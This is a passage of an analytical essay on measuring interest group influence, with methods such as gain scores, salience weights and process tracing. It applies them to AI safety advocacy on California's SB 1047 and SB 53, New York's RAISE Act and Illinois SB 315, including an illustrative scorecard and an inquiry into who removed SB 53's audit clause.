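Language models can take meaning into account. Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, asked models such as GPT-4 to place each sentence or tweet on a scale, then averaged the answers. For texts such as British party manifestos and the tweets of US senators, the best models' estimates correlated above .90 with benchmarks from experts, crowdworkers or recorded votes. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, argue that language models locate policy positions better than experts do.

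Those tests were mostly about parties and politicians. *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to read US lobbying reports and classify each interest group as supporting a bill, opposing it, trying to amend it or monitoring it. The model's labels matched those of human coders in 97% of 391 cases, but the test included only cases in which two people had independently chosen the same label, which left out the harder ones. The model's labels also matched 91% of 1,182 positions in MapLight, a database compiled by hand.

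Many lobbying reports do not make the group's position clear. For these, Kim and colleagues trained a second model to infer the position from the group's connections to lobbyists, bills and legislators. It was right 79% of the time in testing and supplied 70% of the positions in the final dataset, though the team kept only its most confident predictions. Researchers cannot use these inferred positions to test whether connected groups want the same things, because the method is based on the assumption that they tend to. A label such as "support" also does not place a group on a scale from 0 to 100. Instead of using such a scale, Logeart (2024), in *Does Access Mean Success?*, uses GPT-4 and plagiarism-detection software to look for the content of lobbying documents in later changes to EU regulations.

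A model can also be very consistent without measuring what the researcher wants to measure. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, had a language model rate 348 submissions to the EU's consultation on AI regulation for how much concern they showed about safety, rights and whether AI systems can be explained. Five runs gave almost identical ratings, but these barely correlated (.03 to .18) with the same organisations' answers to survey questions on these subjects. Business associations seemed more worried about AI in their submissions than in the survey. Part of the gap arose because the model rated how prominent a concern was in the text, while the survey asked how strong it was. The study looked at concern about risks rather than positions on laws, so it does not show that models misread policy positions. It does show that anyone who uses a model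 to score AI laws needs to check its ratings against other evidence, even when repeated runs agree.

### How much of a gain is luck

Klüver describes success as the sum of influence and luck, and the formulas above make this exact. Recall that *x₀* is the policy that the legislature would have adopted without the group. Then

gain = (|*x₀* − *p*| − |*x* − *p*|) + (|*r* − *p*| − |*x₀* − *p*|)

The first bracket is the group's influence. The second is its luck, the gain it would have had anyway. In the example, the advocates gained 30 points. If the legislature would have passed nothing without them, all 30 points are influence. If it would have passed a law at 25, only 5 points are influence and the other 25 are luck. If it would have passed a law at 40, their campaign lost them 10 points, even though the gain score still shows a success.

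Klüver defends the method by arguing that a systematic pattern across many groups and issues is unlikely to result from luck alone. This argument, like a similar one by Dür and colleagues, fails if a whole category of groups is lucky at once.

Researchers could try to estimate luck by looking at groups that hardly lobby. In the survey behind *Structural lobbying power?*, larger organisations reported doing better even when they lobbied little. Business groups and economically important sectors in the survey also had an advantage on Covid-19 policies. A study that scored only active lobbyists would probably credit some of this advantage to their lobbying.

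The attainment of inactive groups does not measure luck alone, because it also includes the structural power of large employers, which is a form of influence. Separating luck from structural power matters for AI policy because AI developers can offer investment to a state, while small advocacy groups cannot. Groups also tend to lobby hardest when they expect to lose, so inactive groups may have been more likely to get what they wanted anyway.

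### When groups ask for more than they want

Groups may exaggerate their demands to leave room for bargaining. Suppose the advocates who asked for 80 really wanted 50. The law at 30 is then 20 points from their true ideal, not 50, so the distance score greatly understates their success. Their gain is still 50 − 20 = 30. As long as the law falls short of both the true ideal and the stated one, the gain equals how far policy moved, and bluffing does not affect it. The gain score is wrong only when the law goes beyond the true ideal. If the advocates really wanted 20, a law at 30 gave them a gain of 10 points, not 30.

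Klüver defends scoring a group's stated position by arguing that policymakers can respond only to the demands that reach them. This is reasonable for a study of whether policymakers met a group's demands, but scoring stated positions doesn't show whether the group got what it actually wanted.

Pritoni argues that only groups seeking change have a reason to exaggerate, because a group that defends existing policy has that policy as its ideal point. On this basis, Pritoni holds that researchers can treat attainment as influence if they meet two conditions. The group must be defending the status quo, and it must face policymakers whose political make-up stays the same between the formal proposal and the final vote. The second condition is there to limit other explanations for a change in the text. Influence is then the share of the proposed change that the defenders managed to prevent:

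influence (%) = 100 × (proposal − law) / proposal

where both the proposal and the law are measured as amounts of change from existing policy. If a government proposes a law at 60 and the legislature passes it at 30, its opponents score 50%.

Pritoni applied this to a 2006 Italian government decree that exposed professions such as notaries to more competition. Twelve academics rated how much each provision changed existing policy, from 0.25 for an insignificant change to 1 for a very significant one. Parliament then softened the decree, for example by replacing the abolition of minimum fees with a recommendation not to use them. Pritoni calculated the professional bodies' influence at 46.1%.

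In effect, Pritoni uses the government's proposal as an estimate of *x₀*. That is more plausible than assuming nothing would have passed, but members of parliament might have softened the decree without any lobbying. A government that expects resistance may also ask for more than it wants. If the professions had persuaded ministers to weaken the decree before publishing it, the formula would not count that influence.

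The claim that defenders do not exaggerate is also doubtful. A trade association that would accept a weak law may still demand that a legislature pass nothing. Many opponents of a proposal are also not pure defenders. In the EU data, nearly two thirds of business groups had an ideal point other than the reversion point.

For frontier AI laws, Pritoni's approach suits the companies that opposed a bill better than the movement that promoted it. The movement does meet the condition of defending the status quo when it resists a federal override of state laws. But if an override attempt fails outright, the formula gives a score of 100% to every group that opposed it, however little each one did.

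### Issues that are missing or unequal

Preference attainment can only be scored on specific issues. Dür and colleagues acknowledge that their data begin when the Commission makes a proposal, so they miss any success business had in keeping proposals off the agenda. The average loss of 2 points they report for business therefore probably understates how well business does overall.

Researchers can respond by scoring preferences about the agenda itself. *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, describes a study of 56 EU issues based on 185 interviews and 818 media articles. The study measured, among other things, whether groups' preferences about the agenda matched what happened, and citizen groups again did better than business. This method fills part of the gap, but it would still miss an issue that nobody raised with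 an official, a lobbyist or a journalist.

Simple averages also treat a trivial clause and a vital one as equals. The usual remedy is to weight each gain by the issue's salience, meaning here how much it matters to the group:

weighted gain = (*w₁g₁* + *w₂g₂* + …) / (*w₁* + *w₂* + …)

where *g₁* is the group's gain on the first issue, *w₁* is the salience of that issue, and so on. Suppose that a bill requires AI companies to publish safety reports, which gives advocates a gain of 30, but also shields the companies from lawsuits, which costs the advocates 20. The simple average is a gain of 5. If the lawsuits matter three times as much to the advocates, the weighted average is (30 − 60)/4, a loss of 7.5.

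The weights can turn a win into a loss, so their source matters. Bernhagen and his co-authors used none. They thought that officials could report a group's position fairly well but not how much the group cared, and they expected nearly every group that officials remembered to have a major stake. That second reason is weaker for a long AI bill, where one organisation may care mostly about whistleblowers and another about lawsuits. Pritoni's expert ratings acted as a kind of weight by counting a provision more if it changed more of existing policy, but they measured the size of the change, not how much anyone cared about it.

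Language models may be another source of weights. *Measuring issue importance for political parties using LLMs* found that they could produce meaningful, if imperfect, estimates of how much importance parties attach to different issues in their manifestos. Whatever the source, the researcher should base the weights on what a group said before the decision, because afterwards the group has an incentive to say that the clauses it won were the ones that mattered.

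## How do AI safety positions score against the laws that passed?

Whether the AI safety movement won or lost on SB 53, the law California passed in 2025, depends on the baseline. Scored clause by clause, the law is a win for the movement compared with having no law, but a loss compared with a draft of the same bill from two months earlier or with the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

The scores below are an original illustration, not published data. They apply the gain score, which measures how far a decision moved policy towards a group. Readers who disagree with a judgement can change it and recalculate the scores.

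### How the bills changed

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both California bills. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action formally sponsored the first, SB 1047, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar harms, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing them. Developers also had to keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and give the state attorney general their unredacted safety plan on request.

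SB 1047 had already changed in the legislature. The June 2024 version required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, a stricter standard than reasonable care. It also required a certificate from a state-accredited auditor, starting in 2028. The final version dropped the certificate but brought the audits forward to 2026.

Newsom agreed in his veto message that the state needed safety protocols, but objected that SB 1047 singled out models by cost and size. He then commissioned a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessment of risks. Wiener based SB 53 on that report.

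The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) published two analyses of SB 53, in July and September. After the bill reached the committee in July, the committee strengthened it with amendments that Wiener accepted. These added annual audits from 2030, set the previously unspecified fines at up to $10 million, and required developers to disclose whether they could shut down their models. They also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, but narrowed the bill by exempting companies with annual revenue of $100 million or less.

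Much of this was gone by September 5. In the committee's September analysis, the cuts include:

- The legislature dropped the audit duty.
- It reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- It raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million.
- It removed contractors from whistleblower protection.
- It took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology makes annual recommendations instead.
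- It no longer made companies publish risk assessments of models that they use internally. They send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services instead.
- It barred local governments from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 and the Senate passed it 29 to 8, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

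New York's RAISE Act was similarly narrowed, but after the legislature had passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and on March 27, 2026 she signed a chapter amendment, a second law that revises one just enacted. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a repeat violation $3 million instead of $30 million. The amendment also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold.

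Some of the New York changes added provisions to the bill. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final law gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers have to pay for that office. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that this charge was in neither the earlier versions of the bill nor the California law.

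Illinois restored the audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start in 2028.

This table compares the six versions on eight contested clauses. All six also use a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations.

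| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, July draft | SB 53, signed | RAISE, as passed | RAISE, final | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Annual from 2026 | Annual from 2030 | None | None | None | Annual from 2028 |
| Liability | State can sue for damages | Penalties only | Penalties only | Penalties only | Penalties only | Penalties only |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $10,000 to $10m, by type of violation | $1m | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |
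| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | Same deadlines, fewer incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees in safety roles | – | No separate section | Employees |
| Size threshold for main duties | $100m to train the model | $100m revenue | $500m revenue | $100m spent on compute | $500m revenue | $500m revenue |
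| Unredacted safety plans | Attorney general, on request | No access | No access | State officials can inspect | New office can add reporting duties | State gets risk summaries |
| Shutdown | Must be able to | Must disclose whether able to | None | None | None | None |

The cell is empty because the best available description of the RAISE Act may refer to the wrong version. The California committee credited the act with whistleblower protection for employees and contractors, but it cited an earlier print of the bill. The same mistake may have affected SB 53. In July the committee cited audits in the RAISE Act as one reason to add them in California, but MultiState reports that New York's legislators had already removed them by amendment.

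Press accounts can mislead in the same way. The San Francisco Public Press dated the change from 100 to 50 casualties to September, but the committee had already included it in its July amendments. The newspaper also described the $1 million penalty as a punishment for causing a mass-casualty event, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets no penalty for causing harm. It penalizes a company for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about risk, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own safety framework.

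### Coding the clauses

To score a law, a coder has to decide what the movement wanted. The simplest choice is the strongest bill that movement organisations formally sponsored and that reached the governor, which was SB 1047. The coding rules are:

1. SB 1047 scores 3 on every clause.
2. Another version loses one point for each way in which its clause is weaker, such as a later start, a slower deadline, narrower coverage or a lower maximum.
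3. A clause that still imposes a binding duty scores at least 1.
4. A clause scores 0 if it is missing, or if it only makes companies disclose what they do. A company could comply with such a clause by disclosing that it does nothing.

Since the movement's preferred policy is at the top of every scale, its gain is the law's score minus the baseline's score.

| Clause | SB 1047 | SB 53, July draft | SB 53, signed | Scores another coder could defend |
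|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | 3 | 1 | 0 | |
| Liability | 3 | 0 | 0 | |
| Maximum penalty | 3 | 2 | 2 | Signed: 1 |
| Incident reports | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Whistleblowers | 3 | 3 | 1 | Signed: 2 |
| Size threshold | 3 | 2 | 1 | Signed: 2 |
| Unredacted safety plans | 3 | 0 | 0 | Signed: 1 |
| Shutdown | 3 | 0 | 0 | July: 1 |
| **Total** | **24** | **10** | **5** | **July: 10 or 11; signed: 4 to 8** |

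The July draft scores only 1 on audits because they would have started four years later than SB 1047's, and the state would have received only a summary. On incident reports it loses a point for allowing 15 days instead of 72 hours. The signed law loses another because a company whose model weights are stolen now has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. (Model weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and whoever has them can train away its safeguards.)

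The penalty score is the most surprising, because the cut from $10 million to $1 million looks large. The $10 million maximum in the July draft applied only to a company that knowingly broke the law, created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and had done so before. A first violation of that kind carried at most $1 million. The maximum was $100,000 if the violation was either knowing or dangerous but not both, and $10,000 if it was neither. A first offender in that last group could avoid the fine by fixing the problem within 30 days.

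The signed law allows a fine of up to $1 million for any violation by a large developer, depending on its severity. The maximum therefore fell for the worst repeat offences, stayed the same for the worst first offences, and rose for all other violations. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error".

SB 53 is tougher than SB 1047 in one respect, because it can fine a company simply for failing to publish its safety plan. The large fines in SB 1047, which would have started at $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, applied only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Even so, a coder who looked only at the highest possible fine would reasonably give SB 53 a 1 instead of a 2.

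On whistleblower protection, the signed version of SB 53 loses one point for leaving out contractors and another for covering only employees who work on the risk of safety incidents. But California already protects any employee who reports a violation of law, and SB 53 leaves that protection in place. A coder who took that protection into account would give SB 53 a 2.

The size threshold is harder to judge. Raising it from $100 million to $500 million exempted medium-sized developers from the main duties. But the July draft had placed no duties on developers with revenue under $100 million, while the signed law makes every developer of a frontier model report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish basic information. These duties are weak for the smaller companies because the civil penalties apply only to the large ones. The change also made little practical difference at first, since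 the five Bay Area companies that the San Francisco Public Press counted as covered by the law (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) are all very large.

It isn't clear that the movement wanted a low threshold. In a July letter, the Secure AI Project (one of SB 53's sponsors) and its allies praised the bill for not burdening smaller companies. The trade associations argued that the law should not leave out small developers, such as China's DeepSeek, because they can build dangerous models. The governor's experts had also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. Coders who used these statements to decide whether a higher or lower threshold counts as a gain could reverse the score on this clause.

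The last two disputes are about disclosure. No version of SB 53 lets the state read the parts of a safety plan that a company has blacked out, but the signed law requires large developers to send the state summaries of risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Some coders would give a point for that. Others might give the July draft a point for making companies disclose whether they could shut down their models.

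### Three baselines, three verdicts

With no frontier AI law as the baseline, every clause starts at 0.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | SB 53 as signed | Gain | Range if the disputed scores change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | 5 | +5 | +4 to +8 |
| July draft | 10 | 5 | −5 | −7 to −2 |
| SB 1047 | 24 | 5 | −19 | −20 to −16 |

The choice of baseline matters more than any single judgement about a clause, because it changes whether a result counts as a gain or a loss. The disputed judgements change only the size of the gain or loss.

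The right baseline for measuring lobbying success is having no law, because that was the reversion point, the policy that would have applied if SB 53 had failed. A comparison with the July draft measures how the bargaining went in its last two months, which is useful for deciding where to look for the causes of the cuts. The comparison with SB 1047 shows how far the law fell short of what the movement had tried to get a year earlier. The 19 points shouldn't all be counted as losses in 2025, because SB 1047 had already been vetoed.

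People who describe SB 53 tend to compare it with the baseline that suits them, as two accurate comparisons show. Anthropic, writing in support of the law, contrasted its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The San Francisco Public Press, which emphasised what the law had lost, compared it with its July draft, with SB 1047, and with the version of the RAISE Act then awaiting Hochul's decision.

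Even "the July draft" can mean more than one text. The scores use the bill as the committee amended it in mid-July. A coder who started from the July 8 text would find no loss on audits, because that text didn't require them, and a bigger loss on company size, because it had no revenue threshold. The audit requirement, whose removal critics regarded as a major defeat, was in SB 53 for less than two months.

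The eight clauses also omit SB 53's main requirements, which are that large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The July draft contained similar duties in more detail, and SB 1047 required a published safety plan, so the omission matters most when SB 53 is compared with no law, where +5 understates the movement's gain.

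How much the score understates the law's effect depends on what companies would have done anyway. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. If so, the law changed companies' legal duties much more than their behaviour in the first year. The benefit would come later, if a company wanted to disclose less because of competition and the law stopped it.

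Adding up the scores also assumes that all clauses matter equally. If audits counted three times as much as any other clause, the loss against the July draft would grow from five points to seven. In the unweighted scores, the two most prominent cuts, to audits and the maximum penalty, account for only one of the five lost points. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which the sponsors had argued for at length, account for three.

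### What the sponsors asked for

Researchers can also use position letters to establish what a group wanted. The Secure AI Project's July letter defended six features of SB 53. The signed law largely included two of them: published safety frameworks that companies have to follow, and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, if the state funds it. It included weaker versions of three others: reports on new models, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The sixth, the attorney general's power to update which companies the law covers, became a power to recommend changes.

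Measured against the sponsors' 2025 letter, SB 53 looks like a clear success, since they got at least part of nearly everything they asked for. They got under a quarter of the points when measured against SB 1047. Encode Justice sponsored both bills, and there is no reason to think it had stopped wanting audits or liability. After a veto, a sensible sponsor asks for what the governor might sign. Groups can therefore understate their demands as well as exaggerate them, and a researcher who relied only on the 2025 letter would count this retreat as a success.

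Supporters' letters are also a weak guide to what a group wants, because they defend whatever the bill contains when the group writes. The July letter did not ask for audits, which the committee had not yet added. The committee also warned in September that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. SB 1047 is therefore a better guide than the letter to what the movement wanted, although it was also a compromise by the time it passed. The movement's ideal may score above 24 points, and the ideal of organisations that want to stop the development of superintelligence altogether certainly does.

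Letters from opponents can mislead in the other direction. In September the three trade associations listed their remaining objections. They wanted a focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, clearer rules for companies that modify someone else's model, better protection of trade secrets, no special whistleblower rules, and softer penalties and deadlines. The law met essentially none of these demands. A coder working from that letter would conclude that the industry had failed completely, even though the bill had just lost half its points. A late letter lists only what a group has not yet won, so coders should use the earliest letter they can find, or the whole series.

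### Counting laws in several states

The California, New York and Illinois laws are too similar to count as three separate victories. DLA Piper (2026) found their scope and substance very similar apart from the Illinois audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* likewise describes nearly identical definitions and requirements, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as the basis for a national standard.

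Other states' laws change the reversion point for a large developer. If Illinois had passed nothing in 2026, OpenAI and Google would still have had to publish safety frameworks under California law, and New York would still have required them to report incidents within 72 hours once its law took effect. Nationally, Illinois mainly added the audits. Giving Illinois full marks for published frameworks would count the same gain a third time.

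The audits are a substantial addition, with no equivalent in California or New York law according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They start two years earlier than those in California's July draft would have. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also mentions duties to publish audit results, which brings the audits closer to those in SB 1047. Under the coding rules above, Illinois would score at least 1 on audits and perhaps 2.

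Advocates who lose a clause in one state may still get its effect from another state's law. A company that hires an auditor to comply with Illinois law will have an audit whether or not California requires one. But California's attorney general cannot enforce the Illinois duty, and a company might argue that the duty applies only to its business in Illinois. Scoring each law separately shows how much each legislature gave the movement, while combining the strictest clause from each state better shows what large developers now have to do.

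New York's law shows how a single total score can mislead. Between the version that passed and the final one, the movement lost nine tenths of the maximum fine and some coverage of smaller companies, but gained a permanent office that can write rules, including on "additional reporting or publication requirements". Scoring the law on the eight clauses barely captures that office. The amended law could turn out stricter than the original if the office uses its powers, while the lower fines will matter more if it doesn't. The score would then depend on how officials carry out the law, which nobody can code from the text.

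### The EU AI Act, voluntary commitments and pending bills

The European Union's AI Act is harder to score because its scope is much wider. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, used responses to public consultations to study what companies, charities and other organisations wanted. All types of organisation expressed concern about AI and supported some form of regulation. Businesses were less concerned than the others and preferred laxer rules, and the gap was larger in countries with more competitive AI industries.

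These findings show the groups' positions, which are the first thing a score requires, but not who got what they wanted. They also show little about positions on the clauses that matter most to the AI safety movement, because the EU added its rules for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models, only after the consultations. Those rules presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. An organisation that had asked for "strict regulation" before anyone proposed a threshold had no position on it that a researcher could score.

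Rating the text of the submissions does not solve this problem, because Batzdorfer and Santagiustina's ratings matched the survey answers poorly. Organisations also chose whether to respond, so even perfect ratings would cover only the respondents, not everyone with an interest in the law.

Voluntary commitments, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, need a separate column. If a company promises in the accord to hire an outside auditor, the coding rules score the promise 0 because it creates no binding duty. The promise still matters because it becomes part of the reversion point for later laws. A later law requiring audits will make a real difference if the company has abandoned its promise, but will change the company's behaviour less than the score suggests if the promise has been kept. A coder should therefore record what the company promised, by what date, who can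 check, and whether it happened.

A pending federal bill gets no score until it becomes law, so anyone updating the scorecard has to check its current status. A new federal law could also change the scores of existing state laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so its score would fall from 5 to 0 if a federal law overrode the states and put nothing in their place. A federal law with audits and stronger penalties could leave the movement better off, even if it removed three state laws. Its score should then be measured against those state laws rather than against having no law at all.

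## What can process tracing show about why a law changed?

SB 53 lost its audit requirement in late summer 2025. A score can record that change but can't show what caused it. Political scientists use process tracing, which follows a single case step by step, to find out why a clause was removed or why a law passed at all.

The researcher first writes a possible explanation as a chain of steps, any of which could turn out to be false. Suppose a safety group claims it got a whistleblower clause into a state bill. The chain might be that the group sent a draft to the senator's staff in March, the staff passed it to the lawyers who write bills, and the clause appeared in April. The researcher then writes rival chains. For example, a labour union might have asked for the same clause in January, or the staff might have copied it from another state's law.

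Next, the researcher lists the evidence each chain would have left behind. If the group supplied the clause, the staff's files should contain its draft, dated before April. If the staff copied another state, the clause should share that state's wording. The researcher makes this list before searching for evidence because almost any document can seem to support a story they already believe.

### Four tests

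Some evidence matters more than other evidence. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts it with two questions. Does an explanation have to pass this test to survive? And is passing enough to confirm it? The answers produce four kinds of test:

- A straw in the wind is neither necessary nor sufficient. A lobbyist met the senator a week before an amendment, for example, but lobbyists meet senators all the time.
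- An explanation has to pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does not confirm it. A group must have existed before the change it supposedly caused. The French AI company Mistral, founded in April 2023, therefore cannot be the reason why EU governments softened their position on AI models in December 2022.
- A smoking gun confirms an explanation, but its absence does not rule the explanation out. An email in which a governor's aide tells a senator to drop a clause or expect a veto would be one. Aides can also say such things by phone, so a missing email proves little.
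- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. A complete file might show that only one group proposed a clause, that the senator refused it, and that the senator gave in solely because of that group's arguments.

A single piece of evidence is rarely doubly decisive, so researchers usually have to combine weaker pieces. Collier illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story about a dead racehorse trainer. Holmes eliminates two human suspects with hoop tests, and several straws in the wind then point to the horse.

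The same clue can count as a different test depending on what the researcher assumes. One of Holmes's suspects is timid, which eliminates him only if timid men never strike savage blows. Similarly, a group's absence from a senator's published list of meetings eliminates it only if the list is complete. James Mahoney, another specialist in the method, warns that when researchers doubt such assumptions, hoop tests and smoking guns become straws in the wind.

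### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, observes that the four tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, which is a rule for updating a belief when new evidence arrives. Suppose a researcher starts with a probability of 0.5 that advocates made a difference to a bill. The researcher then finds a legislator's notes, which repeat the advocates' main argument. Such notes would exist with a probability of 0.6 if the advocates mattered, the researcher guesses, and 0.2 if they did not. The new probability is

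(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

If a thorough search had turned up no notes, the probability would have fallen to 0.33. The four tests differ only in the two guesses. The probabilities below are invented, and each row starts from 0.5:

| Test | Chance of the evidence if advocates mattered | Chance if they did not | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
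| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Hoop | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The result depends heavily on the guesses. Someone who thinks legislators write down everybody's arguments might replace the 0.2 with 0.5, and the notes would then raise the probability only to 0.55. A sceptic who also started from a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.5 would end at 0.23, while another reasonable person reading the same notes could keep the original guesses and end at 0.75.

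The calculation is still useful because it shows them what they disagree about. For example, they could check how often legislators' notes contain the same argument on bills where the advocates did nothing.

A second, independent clue as strong as the first would raise the probability from 0.75 to 0.90. If the second clue is a news story based on the same notes, the probability should stay at 0.75.

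### A framework for groups that have only information

Environmental groups at international negotiations are a good model for a small movement because they have no vote and usually little money. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, argue that non-governmental organisations (NGOs) have influence when they intentionally pass on information that changes negotiators' behaviour. Andresen and Gulbrandsen note that earlier studies had often confused influence with access, activities or resources.

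Under the framework, a researcher must establish what the NGOs communicated, what the negotiators did afterwards, and whether they would have done it anyway. Interviews, drafts and observation of the talks each have weaknesses, so the researcher checks them against one another. *A Comparative Look at NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Corell and Betsill, 2001) applied the framework to the UN convention on desertification and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, using the same questions for both so that the cases could be compared.

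In their later book *NGO Diplomacy*, Betsill and Corell separate NGOs' effects on the negotiating process from their effects on the outcome. NGOs affect the process when they change how negotiators understand an issue, what is on the agenda, or what position a key government takes. They affect the outcome when they change the text of the agreement. Influence is low if the NGOs took part without either effect, moderate if they affected only the process, and high if they affected both.

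The middle category is useful for studying AI safety groups, because a group can change what legislators argue about for a year and still lose the final vote. But the definition excludes influence that does not depend on information. It leaves out cases where a legislator drops a bill out of fear of a campaign committee's money, or anticipates a lobby's reaction before the lobby has said anything, as the European Commission did in Dür's farm policy example.

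### Who took the audits out of SB 53?

Soon after SB 53 gained an audit requirement in July, it went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee along with 260 other bills, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Twice a year, this committee decides in private which bills will go to a vote. The committee released SB 53 on August 29 with an amendment that weakened it, and dozens more changes followed on September 5, by which time the audit requirement was gone.

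Erik Mebust, a spokesman for Senator Wiener, said that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener also talked to the trade group TechNet. Nobody in the Capitol said they had made the edits. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits and why, Wiener's office replied that it was "unable to answer these questions". Wiener, interviewed 12 days after the September amendments, could not recall many of the details.

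At least four chains could have led to the removal:

| Who caused it | What this should have left behind | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies and trade groups | Objections to the audits from before September 5 | A committee analysis attributes the cuts to "opposition concerns" |
| The governor's office | A veto warning or a list of requested edits | The office took part in the talks, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which required audits |
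| The Appropriations Committee, to save money | An estimate of the audits' cost to the state, and their removal by August 29 | The committee weakened the bill, but companies would have hired the auditors |
| The bill's sponsors, as part of a trade | Drafts in which another clause survives as the audits go | Advocacy groups took part in the talks |

The best single piece of evidence is a September analysis in which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "has since been narrowed in several significant ways" to meet its opponents' concerns. The removal of the audits is the first change listed. This makes the first chain the most likely of the four, but it is not quite a smoking gun. The committee gave the same explanation for 13 changes and did not identify the opponents or the person who gave in to them. The analysis also comes from the committee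 that had added the audits, not from whoever removed them.

Another clause has a similar trace. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat any company that complied with federal or international frameworks as complying with the state's rules. The signed law lets a state agency designate federal rules that companies can follow instead, if those rules are at least as strict. This is much less than OpenAI asked for, and other companies may have made the same request, so the resemblance is straw-in-the-wind evidence of industry influence.

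The second chain is hard to separate from the first, because companies may have complained to the governor, whose staff then told Wiener what Newsom would sign. In a 2019 addendum, Collier points to work by the political scientist Sherry Zaks showing that rival explanations need not exclude one another. Here the governor could be a link in the companies' chain. Newsom's own experts had recommended outside assessment, which counts slightly against a chain that starts with the governor.

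Blatter's *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously* lists "confessions" alongside smoking guns as typical evidence in process tracing. Nobody involved in SB 53 has made one, but they would have reasons to stay silent. A company would not want the public to know that it had killed a safety audit, a governor would not want to look weak, and a sponsor would not want to admit to a bad trade. If silence is about equally likely under all four chains, it gives little reason to favor one over another.

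Better evidence probably exists, but outsiders may never see it because California's open-records law for the legislature exempts preliminary drafts and members' correspondence. A researcher can still compare the published versions of the bill to see whether the audits were removed in August or September, which would help test the cost explanation. Opponents' letters from July and August would provide a hoop test for the first chain, because companies that never objected to audits cannot have got them removed by objecting.

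The removal of audits suggests a limit on the AI safety movement's influence, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The sponsors had not asked for audits in their July letter and may have spent their effort on other clauses, so the removal does not show that companies overcame a determined campaign to keep them. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, has said that having safety advocates in the negotiations helped keep rules on companies' internal use of models in the law. The drafts exchanged that summer could show whether those rules were ever at risk of being removed.

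### Were safety groups needed to defeat the 2025 moratorium?

The US Senate voted publicly against a moratorium on state AI laws, so the order of events is much clearer. The moratorium began as a clause in President Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years.

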